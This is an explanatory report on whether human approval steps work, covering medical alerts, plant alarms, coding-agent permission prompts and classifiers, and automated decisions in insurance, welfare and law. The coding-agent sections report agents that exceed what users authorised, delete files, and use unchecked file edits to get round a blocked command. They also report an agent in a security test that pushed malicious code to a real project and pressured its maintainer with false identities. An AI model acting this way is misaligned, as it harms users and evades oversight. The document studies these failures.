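Doctors can override most alerts and still be right to do so in most cases. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 89% of the overrides appropriate, so doctors wrongly dismissed about 10% of all the alerts. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, but reviewers judged only 29% of those overrides appropriate. These doctors wrongly dismissed about 55% of all their alerts, even though their override rate was lower.

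The reviewers generally agreed, but they could have overlooked the same problems. They also judged the doctors' stated reasons, so a doctor who gave a good reason without thinking about it could still get credit. Harm to patients is a firmer test, but only five of the 23 studies looked at it. All five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

These figures show two problems that need different solutions. If nearly all overrides are appropriate, the alert wastes doctors' time, and the hospital should change or remove it. If many are inappropriate, removing the alert would save time but leave the dangerous orders in place.

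### Limits on alarms in industrial plants

Industrial engineers worry more about alarm floods than about the average number of alarms. In a flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them. The usual threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, according to a paper from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body. Floods happen because the parts of a plant are connected. When one pump stops, pressures, temperatures and flows can move outside their limits within seconds, and each can set off its own alarm.

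The best-known guide to alarm systems is EEMUA 191, which an association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999. The current, fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation drew on the guide for its 2009 standard, ISA-18.2, which became a basis for the international standard IEC 62682.

*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a study for the ship-certification company Lloyd's Register, reproduces the limits from the 2014 edition of the international standard. The limits apply to each operator's console and are averages over at least 30 days.

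| Period | Very likely acceptable | Maximum manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Day | About 144 alarms | About 288 alarms |
| Hour | About 6 | About 12 |
| Ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 |

The equipment maker ABB also uses the lower limit as a rule of thumb in *A simple way to know if your alarm management system is doing its job well*, its simplified version of ISA-18.2. An average can hide floods, because 144 alarms in a day could mean one every ten minutes or nearly all of them in one hour. Under the international standard, a system should therefore also be in flood for no more than about 1% of the time, or roughly 14 minutes a day.

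By these limits, a reviewer who receives sixty approval requests an hour has five times the manageable maximum. The comparison is rough because an operator may have to diagnose a fault and change the process after a single alarm, while some approvals need only a few seconds' thought.

Under EEMUA 191, a signal should be an alarm only if it has a purpose and a defined response, and the operator has enough time to carry out that response. Many approval prompts would fail a similar test, because the reviewer has no realistic reason to refuse or no time to find one.

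Engineers also limit how much safety they expect from a person who answers an alarm. IEC 61511, a standard for safety systems in process plants, normally requires designers to assume that the alarm or the operator will fail at least one time in ten. If a tank would overfill once in ten years without an alarm, designers can claim that adding one will reduce this to once in a hundred years at best.

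Even this credit applies only if the operator has training, a documented response and enough time, and if the alarm doesn't depend on the same sensor whose failure could cause the accident. A designer who applied the same rule to an approval step would need much stronger evidence to assume that reviewers catch more than 90% of errors.

IEC 62061, the standard for industrial machinery, gives alarms no credit, on the grounds that machine operators frequently ignore them and keep working, for reasons that include distraction and commercial pressure.

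Schliemann-Haug found that no maritime regulator or certification company sets a maximum alarm rate for the officer on watch. He adds that installing another alarm is cheaper and easier than working out whether it would improve safety. The officer has to deal with the alarms from every equipment maker, each of which can have a good reason to add one.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of Sunday, July 24, 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire, and operators shut down most of the affected plant but kept one large unit running. About five hours later, an explosion started fires that burned until Tuesday evening.

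*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that a valve at the outlet of a vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, and could then leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The flare system could not cope with that much liquid. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited at a source about 110 metres away.

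In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to HSE's full 1997 investigation report. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly and done nothing else, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm. Each would have received about 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than 12 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood.

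HSE lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures. The control screens gave no overview of the process, so operators could not easily see that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving. The false valve reading would have misled even an operator who took the time to check it. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had several hours before the last 11 minutes in which they could have stopped it.

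An explosion at an Australian gas plant on September 25, 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to a briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas safety group, operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. That is not far above the international standard's maximum for a single operator, and several operators sharing the alarms could have been within it. During one incident the plant produced 8,500 alarms, about 12 a minute.

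The operators at Milford Haven had no time to respond properly to a flood of alarms, while those at the Australian plant had got used to ignoring alarms in normal operation. Keeping the number of alarms within a system's daily limit doesn't guarantee that people will take them seriously. Neither accident shows how often ignored alarms lead to disaster, because investigators rarely write about the days when operators ignored alarms and nothing happened.

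### What the logs leave out

Alarm logs often don't record whether anyone responded. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes an American unit where the monitor's archive recorded whether staff had silenced an alarm or it had stopped by itself. When a low-oxygen alarm stopped by itself, the archive didn't record whether a nurse had given the baby more oxygen or the baby had recovered without help.

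Collecting more alarm data doesn't by itself show which alarms required action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) uses logs of about 13.5 million alarms from intensive care units in Berlin, which lacked this information. The paper presents rules for working it out from patients' records. Under these rules, an alarm counts as actionable if staff made certain changes to the patient's breathing support or medication soon afterwards.

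The rules leave out checking on the patient, which Klopfenstein and colleagues don't count as an intervention, and changing the patient's position, which staff often record late or poorly. An alarm would therefore count as nonactionable whether a nurse hurried to the bed and solved the problem by turning the patient over, or no nurse came and the patient recovered anyway.

Prescribing software often requires doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert. One of the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed was "will monitor". The doctor may have planned to order blood tests, or may have picked the quickest way to close the window. To find out, someone has to check the patient's chart for the tests. Ancker and colleagues would have liked to review their alerts by hand, but there were too many, more than a million.

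## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

In a coding agent, an AI model repeatedly proposes actions, such as running a command, and the program around the model, called the harness, carries them out and returns the results to the model. The harness can also stop before an action and ask the user to approve it. A single session can include hundreds of actions, so the harness needs rules about when to ask.

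*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared six products with different approval rules. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Five of the six also came with a list of patterns for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. If a command's text matches a pattern, the harness allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. These lists are easy to get around by accident because an agent can often get the same effect with a differently worded command.

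When the harness does prompt the user for approval, it usually shows the command itself. In one example from that study, a user told Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a short script to check whether the file existed, make the change and search for the result. It also included an option to skip future prompts for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option would be approving this small edit and, in advance, any later edit that used the same command.

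### Ways to avoid the prompts

"Don't ask again" creates a standing rule from inside a prompt. Users can also write such rules in a settings file, or change the mode of the whole session. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes for Claude Code:

| Mode | What happens to an action that may need approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands, including deletion, go ahead inside the working folder; most others still need approval |
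| Plan | Claude researches and writes a plan, and normally can't edit files until the user approves it |
| Auto | The classifier, a second AI model, allows or blocks it |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | It goes ahead, with a few exceptions |

Two of these modes remove the prompts. "Don't ask" blocks any action the user has not approved in advance, while "bypass permissions" allows nearly everything.

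Most users loosen the controls in some way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. If both figures are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule had one that covers almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

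Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Those sessions had almost no approval step that pressure for speed could weaken.

In Manual mode, a prompt to approve a shell command can now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". One click approves the command and ends most later prompts. The user sees this option just when the agent has interrupted them.

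### Reports of damaged files

Some users who avoid prompts lose files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe attacks or weaknesses that someone found.

Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the agent could act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (six reports involved both). Turning the prompts back on would have helped in the 80 cases only if users had then read them, and the 31 cases with unclear prompts suggest that reading would not always have been enough.

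Strict rules can also lead users to turn them off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that include whether the user could recover, 40% describe permanent loss.

Reports like these can't show how often sessions without approval prompts go wrong. The reported failures also have overlapping causes. The model's mistakes contributed to the failures in 168 reports and shortcomings of the harness to those in 218, so a more attentive user would have been only one of several possible protections.

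### Prompts and plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The August figure was 97%. Anthropic does not explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, but the most careful ones may also have changed modes, or Claude Code may have changed which commands it asks about. Both figures exclude actions that a standing rule or bypass mode allowed without a prompt.

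Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they refuse permission prompts. This comparison within the same product is better evidence of inattention than the low refusal rate alone, because Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The two kinds of refusal mean different things. A user who rejects a plan may prefer another approach, and the menu's refusal option, "No, keep planning", lets them say what to change. Many plan rejections are probably requests for revision that involve no danger.

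Even so, people who use this product are evidently willing to say no. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, and rejecting it may improve the result, whereas a permission prompt shows a single step in code partway through the work, and refusing it mostly causes delay.

Approving a plan can also remove later approval prompts. The first option in the usual menu is "Yes, and use auto mode". A user who chooses it approves only the plan, and the classifier checks the individual actions. If the agent departs from the plan in a way the classifier allows, the user may not find out until the end.

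### What experienced users do

In February 2026, Anthropic studied how users' approval habits change with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

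This looks like a move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and interrupting when necessary (being "on the loop"). Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one.

That trade-off is reasonable for some errors. A user who sees the agent heading towards the wrong design can stop it after ten minutes and lose little, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. The study also counted interruptions without establishing which ones prevented harm, so it doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors.

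The change may have reasons other than growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code's default settings then required users to approve each action manually. Some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the product a few times.

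### How the classifier decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative to bypass mode. It lets read-only actions and edits to project files go ahead. Most other actions go to the classifier, which decides in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about the same material more carefully in the second stage and can clear the action.

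In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This makes the classifier less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or hostile text on a web page. A human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of why a command is safe lacks this protection.

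When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The March tests gave these error rates:

| Stage | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses in 52 real actions that went too far | Misses in 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
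| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which the agent tried to do more than the user had authorised. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

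### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic then tested how carefully people check permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

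The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught 800 commands that the testers missed, while the testers caught six that the classifier missed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
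| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have caught 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were probably hard for both people and software to recognise, so their errors were not independent.

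Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a difference between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Randomly assigning the command's position would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

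Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall result. If every tester had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, instead of 13.6%.

### How far the trial's result applies

The testers were not working on their own code and no real database was at risk, so they had much less reason to read the command than a developer whose own files are in the folder. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The trial can't show which of these opposing influences was stronger. Its large sample makes 13.6% a precise estimate, but only for paid testers in that environment.

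Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product, and had already built auto mode, which did better. It published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, though the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design choices to explain.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the classifier or the testers, which is a more serious gap. Either could have scored 100% in this trial by rejecting every command. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that the classifier does not block everything, but it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own employees.

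Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many of the blocks were correct.

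People do much better with other prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described every action in plain language, including any amount of money and who would receive a message.

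| Design | Average prompts per person | Share of the seven excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model decides which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant writes standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who reviewed every action spent an average of about eight seconds on each, and still blocked well over half of the excessive ones. In the second design, the model sent all seven excessive actions to the participant, so any that went through had been approved by a person. Fewer prompts did not visibly make people more careful.

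The standing rules did worst mainly because participants approved excessive actions when asked. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went through did so automatically. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

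Yan's 60% and Anthropic's 13.6% measure different abilities. Excessive actions made up 39% of Yan's prompts, so participants soon had reason to expect them. The session was also far too short for anyone to answer 50 prompts, and the excessive actions were less harmful. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport without being asked to, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. They objected most when they could see what was wrong. The testers' poor result may therefore be due as much to prompts written in code as to people's capacity to review.

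### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

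These are real projects with real owners, which answers one objection to the trial, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand, so manual sessions may have included more work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Auto mode sessions may have run longer, which would give them more opportunities for harm. Without random assignment, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the mode.

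The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 63 in each that contained serious unrequested harm. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, serious harm would make up 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions. These match the published figures, even though the two modes would be equally harmful. Anthropic could settle this by reporting serious harm as a share of all sessions in each mode, adjusted for the kind of work.

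### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. The requests covered four tasks, which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* lists as removing old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), cancelling jobs on a shared computer system, restarting services, and cleaning up leftover files. The requests varied in how exactly they named the target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the setting was.

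The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 115 of these, or 81%. The published totals and rates are enough to reconstruct where the misses occurred:

| What auto mode did | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocked it | 27 | 22 |
| The classifier allowed it | 64 | 47 |
| It was a file edit that skipped the classifier | 51 | 42 |

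Almost half of the misses never reached the classifier. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often edited a project file to get the same result, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. Even among the actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

This is consistent with the 89% from Anthropic's trial. The trial used clearly dangerous commands, while Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The same command to delete a branch may do what the user wants or destroy a colleague's work. More than half of the actions in Ji and colleagues' test were unauthorised, far more than in ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, so 81% may not be the current miss rate.

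The test still identifies a real weakness, the same one Anthropic found in March, when its classifier detected dangerous actions but misjudged whether the user had consented to them. The false alarm rate was also much higher on ambiguous actions (31.9%) than on ordinary ones (0.4%).

Ji and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so their result can't show that people would do better. People might, because users know which jobs and branches are theirs, whereas the classifier's answer is a guess based on the conversation. A prompt worded "Is this job yours?" would use that knowledge, but a prompt that shows only the command leaves the user to work out that ownership is what they need to check.

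### From an option to the default

In February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode that replaces individual approvals with an automatic check, as an opt-in research preview for Team plan customers. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, although sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law.

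Anthropic's data suggested that many users had already stopped checking carefully. Auto mode restores a check for users who had been running in bypass mode but removes one for users who had been reading every command, and the default changed for both groups.

The August data covers only Claude Code. In the other apps, people may be approving a message or a purchase, which is closer to the tasks of Yan's imaginary assistant than to those in the coding trial. In Yan's study, people blocked more than half of the excessive actions. The 13.6% figure is therefore weak support for removing approvals outside programming.

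Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI security, accepted in August that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He wanted more independent confirmation. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop a malicious software package that tells the agent to download another package before running the tests. A human reviewer would probably approve the download too, because installing packages is routine.

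Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on), even though people in its own trial missed most of the clearly dangerous commands. In Manual mode, the user's review replaces the classifier's, so a user who follows this advice but approves the prompts without checking them carefully has less protection than the classifier would have given.

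The advice makes sense if the user reviews only a few risky changes, knows the system and reads each command. Such a reviewer would be quite different from a paid tester on their fiftieth prompt. The advice depends on how often developers catch mistakes when reviewing a few risky changes to their own live systems, and nobody has published that rate.

### A refusal that stopped harmful code

In July 2026, a human approval step stopped harmful code from an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went beyond the exercise and proposed the code to a real, public software project. The agent created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who still refused the code.

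SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a university student had warned the maintainer that the contribution was malicious. AISI adds that a member of the public had suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

This approval differed from a permission prompt in several ways that favoured the reviewer. The code could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, and the maintainer did not have to decide within seconds. The warning came from somebody who had nothing to gain from the code being accepted. The maintainer was also responsible for the project, and refusing a stranger's contribution delayed only the stranger's work.

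One success does not show how often maintainers catch harmful contributions, because nobody knows how many such contributions other maintainers have accepted. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

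## Bulk sign-off in insurance, benefits and hiring, and the legal tests for real review

Insurers and government agencies also have staff approve decisions, and one official may sign thousands of payment decisions a month. The best-documented case is Cigna, an American health insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published figures from the company's internal records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

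At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At six minutes each, they would take 30,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for almost 90 doctors.

### How Cigna denied claims in bulk

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Typically, a nurse screens the claim first, and then the doctor, called a medical director, reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them.

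PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, removed most of that cost. Alan Muney and his team at Cigna listed the tests and treatments that the company would accept for each illness. Software compared claims with the list and marked the mismatches for denial. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The software only has to look up pairs of codes, which doesn't require advanced AI.

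Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. In the first two months of 2022, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims and another more than 80,000.

Cigna's plans for one nerve test show why it had little reason to review these denials properly. In 2014, the company estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full review cost $200, reviewing all of those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, which is more than the estimated savings.

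Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said its PxDx software was meant to speed up payment by immediately approving claims with the right diagnosis code. It also said the system never denies anyone care, since the review takes place after treatment. Muney argued that the list only identified claims Cigna already had the right to deny.

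Fast payment may well be a benefit of PxDx, but it doesn't explain how a doctor could examine a denial in 1.2 seconds. Muney's argument is stronger. If the list is medically sound, most of the denials could be correct even though no doctor checked them. But software that only compares codes will miss anything the codes leave out.

When Nick van Terheyden had bone pain, his doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

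Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so 95% of the denials would stand, right or wrong, even if every appeal succeeded. Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within a public programme, appealed about one in five denials of advance approval for treatment. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures a congressional committee chair cited in a letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also covered. That success rate can't be used as an error rate for PxDx, because the claims were of a different kind and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

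### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary, so the case may test whether signing a batch counts as deciding. Cigna replied that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

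In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also shows how hard it is for patients to know how an insurer reached a decision. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a particular kind of letter and that three of the six plaintiffs had not received one. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that those three could not sue over PxDx. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let them refile with more facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

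By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a schedule for arguing over class certification, which would let the remaining plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. The last brief would be due in March 2027, and the court had set trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Unless the parties settle, it will probably be at least a year before anyone knows whether Cigna's form of review was lawful.

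### Robodebt and the removal of officers' checks

Cigna kept a doctor's signature on its denials. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, mostly removed the human check.

The Robodebt scheme was designed to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Previously, government officers had investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records. Under the scheme, the recipient had to explain the mismatch. If they didn't, the software spread their annual income evenly across the year and used the average to calculate a debt.

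Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Her average income over the year was A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would record A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits and calculate a debt she didn't owe. An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake.

At its busiest, Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters a week, whereas the government had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that an average alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine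 Holmes, described the scheme in 2023 as "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal."

Restoring officers' sign-off on each debt would not have been enough, because the calculation itself was wrong. The department had sometimes used averages even when officers handled the cases. An officer who approved the average without asking for payslips would have approved the same false debt.

Successful appeals did not stop the scheme either. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a judgment would have been public.

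### How often officials change the result

Some agencies record how often staff depart from a system's recommendation. Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. Officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms. That figure describes the version used before Spain introduced a revised one in 2025.

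Clerks at Polish job centres changed the software's decisions even less often. From 2014, the software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could move people to another group but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported that clerks lacked time to consider the details, feared trouble with their supervisors, or believed the software was objective.

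Nobody knows what percentage of people the Polish software put in the wrong group. If it was 5%, the clerks would have corrected at most 12% of the mistakes, even if every change they made was right.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

European law has had to deal with nominal review because its main rule on automated decisions applies only when no human is really involved. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

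In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of the rule, under which it would no longer apply once an employee had clicked "approve". The guidelines say that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds without opening a file would fail this test, although European law doesn't govern American insurance claims.

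The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If scoring didn't count, the agency could avoid the rule by leaving the final step to the lender.

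The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Departure rates like those from Spain and Poland could therefore matter in court. A low rate suggests that the software effectively decides, but doesn't prove it, because a lender who studied every application independently might also agree with nearly every score.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone. The Act sets no minimum review time, though ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. It also allows solely automated decisions in more situations than before,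 as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, are more specific. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If all three are met, the rules do not apply.

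In all three places, a company can avoid some obligations by showing that a person was really involved. This encourages companies to provide real review, but also to make nominal review look real.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

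Awareness of automation bias may not help much. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, but wrong advice still misled them. A developer could comply with this part of Article 14 by displaying a warning about the bias that users soon stop reading.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify how long a reviewer should have for each decision.

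According to McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but most companies now have until December 2027. McClune complains that nobody explains how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. She also reports that several contractors OpenAI hired to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Even if a company assigns a competent person to every review, that person could therefore leave the checking to another AI.

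### Colorado makes the employer prove the review

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act covers hiring, lending, insurance, housing and other important decisions. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

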